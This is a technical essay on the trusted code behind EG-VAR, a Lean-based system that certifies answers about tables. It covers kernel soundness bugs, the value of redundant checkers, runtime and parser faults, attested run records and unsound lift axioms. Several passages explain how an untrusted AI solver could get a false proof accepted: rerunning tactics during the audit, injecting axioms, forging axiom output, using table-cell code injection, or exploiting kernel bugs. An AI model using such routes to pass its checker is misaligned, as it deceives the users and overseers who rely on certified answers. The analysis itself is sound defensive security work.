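These precautions take time, and some services leave them out. Axiom Math's proof-checking tool trusts the Lean environment "in the interest of scalability". The company warns in the tool's documentation, *verify proof*, that a creative adversary can make invalid proofs look valid, and it refers users with untrusted code to isolated checkers.

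EG-VAR's audit isn't isolated from the solver either. The script processes the generated file again to read the output of `#print axioms`, but the file contains the solver's tactics, so they run again before Lean prints the list. The runtime confines the solver to the body of the proof, but a proof body can contain code that Lean runs. Comparator looks suitable because the runtime could write the goal and the permitted axioms into the challenge file, and the solver would supply only the proof.

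### Kernel bugs in 2026

This isolation does not help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof. Such a fault is called a *soundness bug*, and the usual way to demonstrate one is to prove `False`, which should have no proof.

A proof of `False` would be enough to certify any answer in EG-VAR. In Lean, such a proof yields every theorem and a member of every type, including Verified evidence that Tycho is the largest crater. Ren's separate type for world claims offers no protection once Lean's logic contains a contradiction. The audit might not help, because a kernel bug can produce the contradiction without a suspicious axiom. The solver would only have to use a genuine observation and a genuine lift somewhere in the proof to satisfy the rest of the audit.

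Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its whole release history. In 2026 people began using language models to search proof assistants for such bugs. In March, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven proofs of `False` in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant with a similar logic. Stérin's searches turned up none in Lean's official kernel and two in nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust.

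According to the release notes for version 4.32.1, published on 22 July (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not put users of comparator at risk.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

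*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem in which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained what had happened. The two checkers had unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug made its old version accept the expression that the proof put there. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

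On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. The bug worked even against comparator, so Lean (2026) urged anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well. The bug is CVE-2026-72844 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), published on 20 August, rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected.

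The developers then went through the surrounding code. Lean (2026) listed twelve changes under the heading of kernel soundness with version 4.33.0 on 10 August. Five fixed definite soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of those five problems had affected users of comparator who didn't also run an external checker.

Lean (2026) released version 4.33.1 with further fixes on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`, two in the kernel and one in the runtime that Lean programs run on. The kernel uses the GMP library for arithmetic on very large numbers, so GMP is also part of the trusted computing base. The developers required a newer version of it because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept incorrect results in corner cases.

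According to the notes for version 4.34.0, dated 14 September (Lean, 2026), Selsam's three routes all need deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from an untrusted source, not to people who compile only their own code. Under Ren's threat model, EG-VAR checks proofs from an untrusted source, so the routes matter for it.

The July bug and Selsam's three bugs show how much the checkers have in common. Lean4lean, in the last column, is a third checker, written in Lean.

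| Type of fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check in complicated type definitions | Affected | Not affected, but had a separate bug | Affected |
| Stored results that depended on the order of earlier checks | Affected | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
| Faulty test for whether something is a proposition | Affected | Affected | Believed unaffected |
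| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |

The first fault affected lean4lean because its code for these definitions is a port of the official kernel's. In the third row, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel, although nanoda is a separate program written in a different language.

### What a second checker adds

If a system accepts a proof only when two checkers both accept it, the benefit of the second checker depends on where the bad proofs come from.

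Let $b$ be the chance that a checker currently has an exploitable soundness bug. Let $t$ be the chance that an honest but faulty proof happens to trigger that bug. Real bugs of this kind need such strange input that $t$ must be tiny. With invented values of $b = 0.2$ and $t = 10^{-6}$, and independent errors, the chances that a bad proof gets through are:

| Source of the bad proof | One checker | Two checkers |
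|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | $bt = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $(bt)^2 = 4 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Adversary who knows the bugs | $b = 0.2$ | $b^2 = 0.04$ |

The second checker cuts the risk from honest mistakes by a factor of five million, but the risk from an adversary by only a factor of five. An adversary triggers bugs on purpose, so $t$ no longer reduces the risk, which now depends only on whether both checkers have a bug at the same time. The bugs can differ, since one proof can exploit both, as the Collatz file did.

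The gain shrinks further if the errors aren't independent. In general,

$$P(\text{both have a bug}) = P(A \text{ has a bug}) \times P(B \text{ has a bug} \mid A \text{ has a bug})$$

If the second factor is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the adversary succeeds 10% of the time, and the second checker has only halved the risk. The table of faults gives some reason to expect this. Programmers who implement the same rules can overlook the same awkward case, and they sometimes copy each other's code. A bug that both checkers share makes the attack even easier, because the adversary then needs only one exploit.

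Language models may give the checkers another way to fail together. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July fix, suggested that the two bugs were found so close together because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If so, attackers could find bugs in several checkers at about the same time, though defenders with the same models could also find and fix them. An out-of-date checker is especially risky because its bugs are public.

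The main drawback of adding a second checker to EG-VAR would be some extra abstentions, when one of the checkers wrongly rejects a valid proof. This drawback seems small, but only proofs that avoid `native_decide` would get the full benefit of the second checker.

### More kernels or a smaller one

De Moura concluded from the Collatz episode that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs, but that users need current versions of both. Lean's developers want more proof checkers. They argue that a disagreement between two kernels about a proof exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) listed four kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean, along with a site where anyone can submit another. After the July bug, the organisation that develops Lean promised to invest in more checkers and more testing.

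This argument is strongest for finding bugs, because developers can run many kernels on a huge collection of proofs and investigate every disagreement. It is weaker as a defence for someone who has to decide whether to accept a single hostile proof, because the kernels may agree on that proof.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the same episode with a different question in the title of a post on his blog, Machine Logic: *Why is it all in the kernel?* He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. But the question is a good one, because many of the faults were in an elaborate part of Lean's kernel. Four of the twelve changes in version 4.33.0 concern inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers, for example, are built from zero and "the next number after".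 Lean's kernel contains special code for these definitions, and the harder varieties require a lot of it.

Isabelle's main logic does this work outside the kernel. A separate program constructs each new type from simpler ones and proves its expected properties, so a bug in that program makes the construction fail rather than producing a false theorem. The disadvantage is that this approach takes more basic steps, which would make complete proofs much longer. Proof length matters more for Lean, which stores its proofs so that other programs can recheck them.

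Shrinking the kernel is compatible with writing independent kernels, and would make them more useful. A kernel that needs less code is easier to write from scratch, so developers have less reason to port the hard parts from an existing one, as lean4lean did.

Lean has already moved slightly in this direction by applying the propose-and-check pattern inside its kernel. When a user defines an inductive type, the kernel generates a rule for reasoning about its members. It used to install that rule without checking it, but since version 4.33.1 it has checked the rule first.

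EG-VAR could restrict proofs more than Lean does because its proofs are simple. To certify the largest crater, the solver only has to supply a name and a number and apply a lift. It has no reason to define new types or run its own code inside Lean. A checker that refused any proof that did either would reject few legitimate answers, if any, and would prevent the solver from reaching much of the code involved in the 2026 bugs.

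## The software that runs the tools and records the evidence

In EG-VAR, the runtime assembles the proof file that the kernel checks. The runtime reads the table, runs the queries, writes the results into the file as axioms, and decides which text from the language models may go in. Even a flawless kernel can't catch a mistake in any of these steps, because it checks only the file it receives. Ren describes the tools and the code that connects them to Lean as "auditable but not type-checked end-to-end".

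### Four jobs and how each can go wrong

Suppose a cell in the file contains "1,208". A parser that stops at the first non-digit character would read it as 1. The runtime would record that value, and the kernel would accept a proof based on it. If the question asked which row had the largest value, the correct row might rank last.

Matching names can also introduce errors. In the Inquisition example, the table has "Córdoba" and the formal goal has "cordoba", so some part of the pipeline apparently ignores capitals and accents. This is usually convenient, but it could merge the records of one person named Pena and another named Peña.

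If the search program that runs the query compared diameters as text, it would put "9" above "78", because the character 9 comes after 7. A crater 9 km wide would then rank above Cleopatra, and the kernel would accept the result.

Such a bug can be hard to spot from outside. One of Ren's questions asks how many hurricanes occurred in September. The formal goal counted rows whose month equals "September", and the tool returned 9. But Ren describes the column as holding entries like "September 1979", which don't equal "September". Perhaps nine rows contain the month alone, or perhaps the tool's equality test accepts more than exact matches, but the proof is valid in both cases.

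If the task is to find the largest crater, an indexing error in the software that writes the axioms could pair the maximum with the name from the next row. In Lean, the row is a label with no link to the table, so nothing would contradict the wrong name, and an honest solver would certify the wrong crater.

Some mistakes at this step are harmless. Ren mentions a bug in which the pipeline wrote raw column names while the lifts used standardised ones. A lift can't apply to a column name that doesn't match its own, so a bug like this should lead to abstention.

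*Deciding what a model may insert.* Even if the runtime rejected any proof with a line that starts with `axiom`, a solver could still submit a tactic that adds an axiom through Lean's programming interface. The kernel would accept that axiom, and so would the audit if the axiom had a name like those of the observations.

### What "small" means here

| Code | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Function that writes the proof file | 315 lines of Python |
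| EG-VAR's active Lean prelude | 1,000 lines of Lean |
| Python file that contains the pipeline | over 4,400 lines |
| Lean's reference kernel | 8,000 lines of C++ |

Ren accurately describes the 1,000-line prelude as the full trusted *Lean* code that an auditor must read to evaluate the library's axioms. The total amount of EG-VAR-specific code that needs trust is much larger. The pipeline file alone is more than four times as long as the prelude, and the audit script and the orchestrator are in other files.

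A careful auditor has to read the whole pipeline file. More than a hundred lines of it build the instructions for the solver, and a mistake there might waste a run but shouldn't get a bad proof accepted. But Python doesn't isolate the 315-line function from the rest of the file, so any code in the same process can alter the recorded evidence before that function uses it. Anderson had the same complaint about the operating systems of the early 1970s. If a separate process accepted only tool results and wrote only axioms, it would be fair to count only the 315-line function and the tools as trusted code.

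The table also omits the Python interpreter, its libraries and the operating system, which are far larger than everything in it. No system of this kind therefore has a small trusted base when measured in lines of code. A more useful measure is how much of the trusted code is specific to the system. Millions of users could notice if Python added numbers incorrectly, but only EG-VAR's users are likely to notice a fault in its table reader.

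### Where verified systems have failed

The best evidence on this point comes from distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each had a machine-checked proof of correctness, and they ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code. The team read the code and built a tool that simulated network and disk faults, such as duplicated messages and incomplete writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

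Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None were in the protocols, the intricate rules the computers use to reach agreement, whereas users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems were bigger and had many more users, but the proofs do seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

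EG-VAR's runtime is a shim layer too, and three of the 16 bugs have close parallels in it.

Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't escape the ones in a user's data, so a user could hide a second command inside the first. In EG-VAR, a table cell might contain a quotation mark followed by Lean code. If the runtime copied the cell into the proof file unchanged, the quotation mark would end the string early, and the code after it could declare an axiom. Ren's argument about observations lists the places where the runtime writes axioms, so it doesn't rule out an axiom that arrives inside a cell.

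Verdi also mishandled errors when it restarted after a crash. If the operating system failed to open the file of saved data for any reason, such as too many open files, Verdi treated the file as missing and continued without it. A table tool that returned 0 for a column it had failed to read would make the same mistake. EG-VAR logs a result only if the tool call succeeds, but this prevents such errors only if the tool reports its failures.

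The third bug was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. NuBuild decided whether the code had passed by searching the verifier's printed output, and it stopped at the first message it recognised. If the underlying prover had crashed, the crash message came later, so NuBuild missed it and reported success. IronFleet shipped with a prover that couldn't start because its libraries were for a different type of processor, so any program passed verification, including one that asserted `false`. EG-VAR's audit script also reads printed output, in its case Lean's list of axioms, and the solver's tactics can print messages during the same run. If the script accepted the first text that looked like such a list, a solver could forge one.

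The interface code that caused these bugs was typically a few hundred lines per system. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its interface code. But Fonseca and colleagues didn't examine the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so their study can't show that those layers were sound. The study also covered only three research prototypes, which is a small sample.

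Compilers provide an older example. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled these programs with different compilers and looked for crashes and conflicting results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the original program.

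Fonseca and colleagues report that testers found more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers, 11 of them in CompCert. That is about a third of the average per compiler, though the totals also depend on how hard the testers worked on each one. The location of the bugs is more informative. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the testers found errors in CompCert's unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation stages.

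That blog post is mainly about lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. In April 2026 the blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had the agent attack it. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Over about 19 hours, it ran 16 fuzzers for 105,823,818 executions.

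It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one in the C++ runtime that all Lean programs use. To store an array of $n$ bytes, that runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes of memory. Its 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at $2^{64}$, so for the largest possible $n$ the sum is

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

Lean would then reserve about 23 bytes and start copying a file of any length into them. This is a heap overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program. A 156-byte archive could trigger it, and the bug affected every version of Lean up to that point. Lean's proof-checking process uses the same C++ runtime, so a hostile tactic could presumably have triggered the overflow there too.

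The agent also found that a tiny archive could crash lean-zip if its stated size was several exabytes. The program that unpacks archives relied on that figure and ran out of memory. Nobody had written a specification for that program, so there was nothing to verify it against. The theorem about compression didn't rule out the crash either, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed.

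The string-slicing flaw behind the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also in this low-level code. Trail of Bits found it while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. The flaw involved a memory-safety problem as well as the mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report.

EG-VAR could keep this mismatch out of its proofs by forbidding `native_decide`, but that wouldn't protect ordinary software written in Lean. If someone rewrote EG-VAR's table reader in Lean and proved it correct, the proof would apply to the logical definitions of the string functions, while the computer would run the compiled versions, which might behave differently.

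### Signed records of a run

So far this section has assumed that the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could write a proof file by hand, include an observation from a tool call that never happened, and invent a log to match. Ren asks anyone who publishes EG-VAR's answers as trustworthy to include the proof file, the exact version of the library and lifts, and the relevant part of the log. Others can then recheck the proof without running a language model, but they would have to trust the log unless they also had the table and repeated the tool calls.

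Special hardware can reduce the need for this trust. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it for safety tests of AI models, where the developer doesn't want to reveal the model and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions. Both load encrypted files into a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The procedure is:

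1. The hardware computes hashes of the firmware and software with which the environment started. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if the original changes at all.
2. The environment creates an encryption key. The hardware signs this key and the hashes with a secret key of its own that cannot be extracted.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature, compare the hashes with those of software they have agreed to trust, and send their encrypted files.
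4. The environment runs the test and hashes the model, the test code and the test data. The hardware signs these hashes together with the result, and the signed record goes into a public log.

With $H$ for the hash function, the final record is roughly

$$\text{Sign}\big(\text{startup hashes},\ H(\text{model}),\ H(\text{test code}),\ H(\text{test data}),\ \text{result}\big)$$

Anyone who checks this signature learns that this particular code ran on this model and data and produced this result. Ren notes that EG-VAR's runtime could work inside such an environment. A signed record could then cover the runtime, the table and the proof file, and the operator could no longer invent a tool call or quietly swap the table. (Whether the table was right to begin with is a separate matter.)

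The signature would not show that the code was correct. If the parser read "1,208" as 1, the hardware would sign the wrong result, and every hash would match, because a hash only identifies the program. Once somebody found the bug, the record would still identify every answer that came from the faulty version.

Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which for the prototype was Amazon Web Services. Researchers have broken such environments in several ways, for example by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. Because the signed hashes cover the firmware, users can at least refuse records from versions with known vulnerabilities. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. But breaking any one of these environments would be enough to leak the secret files,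 though this wouldn't matter for EG-VAR if the table were public.

The prototype cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) with a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The same model cost $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection, and an uncompressed version cost $0.12 on a graphics chip. The protected run therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the unprotected one and 48 times as much as the run on the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

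EG-VAR could probably avoid most of this overhead. Since the language models are untrusted, they could stay outside on ordinary hardware. Only the runtime and Lean would need to run inside, and neither needs a graphics chip.

### Which parts could be verified

The query tools are the best candidates for verification. The runtime could copy the whole table into the Lean file and have the kernel compute which crater is largest. `ArgmaxWhere` would need a proper definition, and "the largest value is 78" would become a theorem about the listed rows instead of an axiom. A tool that compared numbers as text would then return an answer that the solver couldn't prove. The kernel computes slowly, so this would suit tables with dozens or perhaps hundreds of rows.

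Ren deliberately left full definitions out of EG-VAR's library, which doesn't even contain the rule that a mean is a sum divided by a count. Leaving such rules to the tools and lifts keeps proofs short and the search for them manageable. With full definitions, proofs would be longer and the solver would probably abstain more often. I think full definitions are still worth adding for small tables, since most of the benchmark questions rest on a single tool result that the kernel currently accepts without checking.

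Developers could also prove that a parser follows a stated rule for reading numbers, but someone would still have to choose the rule. In a German table, "1,208" means 1.208, so the parser that returned 1 would be close to the correct value.

The function that writes the proof file is short enough to rewrite and verify. If the new version built Lean's internal data structures instead of pasting text together, a quotation mark in a cell would be harmless. Ren's claim that every observation follows a tool call now depends on someone having read the code carefully, but it could also be proved as a theorem about the program.

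The Cedar project has about 3.4 lines of proof for each line of its Lean model. At that rate, the 315-line function would need about 1,000 lines of proof, and the whole pipeline file about 15,000. These rough estimates exclude the work of rewriting the code in Lean, and Python code may be easier or harder to verify than Cedar. However, lean-zip suggests that AI agents can now do much of this work.

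Automatic translation might avoid the need to rewrite Python programs in Lean by hand. *Transpiling and Verifying Python in Lean 4* (Gupta, Markopoulos et al., 2026) presents PastaLean, which translates them without using a language model. A proof about the Lean version applies to the original only if the translation behaves exactly as the Python program does, so the translator would become part of the trusted computing base.

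The operating system, the Python interpreter and the hardware would remain unverified, and so would the connections between the verified parts. Testing is the realistic way to check these. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the interfaces that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Some of the tests deliberately made verification fail and checked whether the system detected the failure. These tests were enough to expose the fault in NuBuild.

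## Rules that turn stored values into claims about the world

Suppose the runtime reads a table perfectly and reports that a cell in the population column contains 85,000,000. The user wants to know which country has the most people. The cell can't help unless each row describes a country, the column counts people and another column names the countries. In EG-VAR, the lifts supply this missing information. Here is one of the 63 lifts for the population table, with its name and the column's name shortened:

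```
axiom lift_pop_sum (c : Cond) (v : Value) :
  Evidence Grade.Verified (SumCells "population" c v) ->
  Evidence Grade.Verified (SumWhere "population" c v)
```

In English, this reads: "For any condition *c* and value *v*, if there is Verified evidence that the population cells in the rows meeting *c* add up to *v*, then there is Verified evidence that the countries meeting *c* have a total population of *v*."

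The last two lines differ only in `SumCells` and `SumWhere`, but the first is about cells and the second is about people. Getting from one to the other requires assuming that no country appears twice, that no row is a total of other rows, that every figure uses the same unit, and that every number is a real count. None of these assumptions appears in the lift.

### Four levels of commitment

Ren sorts the ways of formalizing a table into four levels, according to how much they assume about it:

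| Level | Assumption about the table | Claims it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond the layout of rows and columns | Sums, counts and means |
| 2 | Each row can be referred to reliably | The value of a cell in a particular row |
| 3 | Each row describes a thing, and a certain column names it | Properties of named things, and which has the largest value |
| 4 | Both the rows and the columns stand for named things | Relations, such as the result of a match between two players |

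Each level includes the assumptions of the levels listed above it. A plain list of records might stop at level 1, while the crater table reaches level 3 and a grid of match results reaches level 4. If a question needs a level that the table's lifts don't reach, the solver cannot prove an answer, so EG-VAR abstains.

Level 1 assumes more than the table shows. Adding up cells requires only the layout, but claiming that the result is the population of a region requires each row to be a separate place. If `SumWhere` means only "the sum of these cells", the lift is safe, but the certified claim is still about stored values. If it means "the number of people", the lift belongs at level 3 or higher. Ren's level 3 includes a predicate, `EntitySum`, that might mark this difference, but the description of EG-VAR's library doesn't mention it.

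### A total row

Consider a table with two regions and their total:

| Region | Population |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 20 |
| Total | 30 |

A user asks how many people live in the regions altogether. The tool adds up the column and correctly returns 60. The sum lift turns this into the claim that the regions have 60 inhabitants, the kernel accepts the proof, and the audit finds only permitted axioms. EG-VAR certifies 60, although the right answer is 30. The same row affects other questions differently:

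| Question | Correct answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 30 | 60 |
| Number of regions | 2 | 3 |
| Mean population | 15 | 20 |
| Largest region | B | Total |
| Smallest region | A | A |

If there are $n$ regions with a true total of $S$, the certified sum is $2S$ and the certified mean is $2S/(n+1)$ instead of $S/n$. In a long table, the certified mean is almost twice the true one. The smallest region is still correct, so a test that asked only for the smallest region would miss the error. A mistake of this type may explain why EG-VAR certified an answer of 3.1 billion people to the question about Manchu regions.

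The kernel can't catch the mistake because a lift is an axiom. Lean checks only that the lift is well formed, meaning that `SumCells` and `SumWhere` exist and have the right kinds of inputs. A misspelt predicate would fail this check. But if the author had written `MeanWhere` in place of `SumWhere`, the lift would pass, and EG-VAR would certify sums as averages. Defining a mean in Lean as a sum divided by a count would expose that error, but not the mistake with the total row, because 60 divided by 3 is 20.

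Once somebody notices the total row, the repair is easy. The corrected lift requires a sum that leaves the row out:

```
axiom lift_pop_sum (c : Cond) (v : Value) :
  Evidence Grade.Verified (SumCells "population"
    (Cond.and c (Cond.not
      (Cond.propEq "region" (Value.str "total")))) v) ->
  Evidence Grade.Verified (SumWhere "population" c v)
```

The solver now has to request the sum of the other rows, which is 30. Noticing the row is harder, because people and programs tend to treat all the entries in a column as one kind. *StraTyper* (2026), which concerns software that labels columns by their contents, criticises existing methods for giving each column a single type. These methods can't describe a column whose values belong to several types, such as a column of regions that ends in "Total".

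### Units, names and missing values

EG-VAR stores a value as a whole number, a fraction or a piece of text, with no place for a unit. One of Ren's tables has a column called "market value (billion )", where the unit is only part of the column's name and the space before the closing bracket suggests that a currency sign is missing. Mixed units are a worse problem. If a column gives one crater's diameter as 1.2, in kilometres, and another's as 900, in metres, the lift for "largest" certifies the smaller crater as the largest.

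The lift for looking up a property combines two facts about a row, its name and its value, so the result is ambiguous when rows share a name. If a table has two towns called Springfield, with 30,000 and 170,000 inhabitants, EG-VAR can certify either figure as the population of "springfield".

A zero can mean "none" or "no data". Suppose regions A and B have populations of 10 and 20, and region C has a 0 because its data is missing. The certified mean is then 10 instead of 15, and C is certified as the smallest region even though its population is unknown. In the Inquisition example, the table gives Valencia 0 executions in effigy. If that zero stood for a lost record, the certified difference of 34 would be only an upper limit.

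Some databases use a more conspicuous code, such as -1 or 9999. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a check that looks for such a value in at least 0.5% of a column whose other values are non-negative or much smaller. A zero among ordinary counts would rarely stand out this way.

Even if a column is complete and uses a single unit, summing it may be wrong. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) gives the example of inventory, which should mean the latest daily count, not a sum over time. If a warehouse held 100 boxes on each of 30 days, a sum lift would certify 3,000 boxes.

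### What "audited" meant

Language models did most of the curating, though Ren calls the lifts "audited" and attributes them to a curator. Claude Sonnet drafted each table's lifts from its rows and column headers. GPT-5.4 reviewed the drafts in separate sessions, looking for attempts to cheat, mismatches with the question and unsound lifts. Lean then checked the types, and anything that failed went back to Claude. Ren reviewed acceptance rates and recurring faults for whole batches, but didn't edit individual entries.

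All 120 tables ended up with an accepted set of lifts. Ren doesn't report how many unsound lifts the reviewer found, or test how many it missed, so the error rate is unknown. The perfect benchmark score is little evidence of it, because each table got one question, which needed 1.1 tool results on average. If the other catalogues resemble the one with 63 lifts, the benchmark never used most of the lifts.

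Ren argues for this arrangement on the grounds that a curator audits each lift once and every later question can reuse it. The drawback is that errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 questions depend on one lift, which has a 1% chance of being wrong and spoiling every answer. The expected number of wrong answers is 10, the same as if each question had its own rule with a 1% chance of error. But separate rules would nearly always produce a few wrong answers, whereas the shared lift has a 99% chance of producing none and a 1% chance of producing 1,000.

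A large catalogue is also likely to contain a mistake somewhere. If each of 63 lifts independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one bad lift would be

$$1 - 0.99^{63} \approx 0.47$$

Clustering does make errors easier to repair. Each proof depends on named lifts, so an operator who discovers a bad lift can find and withdraw every answer that used it. That is much harder when a model interprets the table afresh for each question. Auditing each lift once is therefore sensible, but a lift that will support 1,000 answers needs far more scrutiny than a single answer would get, and it is not clear that EG-VAR's lifts received it.

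### Lifts that contradict each other

Two lifts can support contradictory claims, and so can one lift applied to two rows, as with the two Springfields. If both populations were stated as ordinary Lean axioms, they would imply that 30,000 = 170,000, and any statement could then be proved.

EG-VAR blocks this step by giving world claims a separate type, `WProp`. A lift produces only evidence, which Lean treats as data, and no rule turns the evidence for both populations into that equation.

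No set of lifts from evidence to evidence can make Lean's logic contradictory, because the logic allows for the possibility that every claim about the world, true or false, has evidence. In that case every lift would hold, since the evidence in its conclusion would always exist. For the same reason, the kernel can't recognise a bad lift.

The protection fails if a lift turns evidence into a proof of an ordinary Lean proposition. For example, a careful curator might add a rule that a town has only one population, so that evidence for two populations becomes a proof that they are equal. Applied to Springfield, this rule would prove the false equation, and any proposition could then be proved from it. It is safer to check the table for duplicate names before anyone uses it.

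Containment also leaves the original conflict unresolved. If a user asked whether Springfield has more than 100,000 people, EG-VAR could certify either "yes" or "no", depending on which row the solver looked up, and the reader could not tell from the proof that the other row existed.

### How often people misread data

No published study gives an error rate for lifts. The closest evidence comes from systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Organisations that use such systems often write down what their data mean in a *semantic layer*, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formal mapping from the user's concepts to the database's structure. A semantic layer might specify that "revenue" excludes cancelled orders.

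BIRD, a popular benchmark for these systems, comes with human-written hints, such as that "female" means `gender = 'F'`. Each hint serves as a lift for a single question. *SEED* (Yun and Lee, 2025) reviewed the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set and found that 148 had no hint and 105 had a wrong one, so about one in thirteen of the existing hints was wrong. One gave a value as "restricted" where the database had "Restricted", and another used the column of superhero names when the question asked for full names. Correcting the 105 hints raised the accuracy of four small models on those questions by 7.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

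Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the questions and reference queries as well as the hints. They found at least one error in 263 of 498 items from BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 items from another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). Many of these errors were ambiguous questions or mistakes in the query. Errors due to a poor understanding of the data or its layout affected 152 of the BIRD items checked (31%) and 44 of the Spider 2.0-Snow items (36%).

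Some of these cases closely resemble bad lifts. In a database of Californian schools, the column `rtype` distinguishes schools from school districts, but the documentation called it "unuseful", so several reference queries about schools failed to exclude the districts. In a student club's database, one event can have several rows in the budget table, but some reference queries didn't add them up. *SALUS* (2026), which also looks for errors in BIRD, cites a question about the hair colour of "the human superhero who is 185 cm tall", although several superheroes fit that description.

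Other audits of BIRD's development set found different error rates. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 items, or 27%. *GBV-SQL* (2025) found faulty reference answers in over 30% of a 10% sample, and Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen items. The rates probably differ partly because some audits searched more thoroughly than others. In the set of 498 items, an earlier audit by SQL experts had found 161 of the 263 errors now known, so it either missed the other 39% or applied a looser standard.

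All these figures include mistakes unrelated to interpreting data, and BIRD's databases are more complicated than the single tables in EG-VAR's tests, so errors in lifts may well be rarer. But unlike a hint, which only has to be right for one question, a lift has to be right for every question that might use it.

Even correct rules help only if the model follows them. In a study from Cube, a company that makes semantic layers, Rumiantsau and Fokeev asked three leading models 100 questions about a retail database. The models got 45.5% to 50.5% right when they had only a description of the tables and columns, and 67.7% to 68.7% when they also had a short document explaining what the data meant. EG-VAR avoids part of this problem because the kernel forces the solver to use the lifts exactly as written, but this means it enforces bad lifts too.

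### Checks that could catch a bad lift

A curator could test a catalogue on a small invented table that contains a total row, a duplicate name and a missing value. The curator would work out the correct answers by hand, then check which answers the lifts can certify. Jin and Zhu tested queries in a similar way. For six of the 100 items they sampled, they changed the data so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result by luck. One query looked for the slowest lap in a Formula 1 race by sorting the times as text, so they added a lap of 11:00.365, which text sorting puts before any time that starts with 2. They wanted to grade systems fairly, so they didn't measure what share of errors such rows would expose.

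Simple constraints can find some problems in the real table. If a column of names has fewer distinct values than rows, it contains duplicates or blanks. A grand total equals half the sum of a column that includes it, so a program can flag any row with that property, though this test would miss subtotals and rounded totals. Requiring a unit for every numeric column would at least make the curator look for one. No one has published an evaluation of these constraints on lifts.

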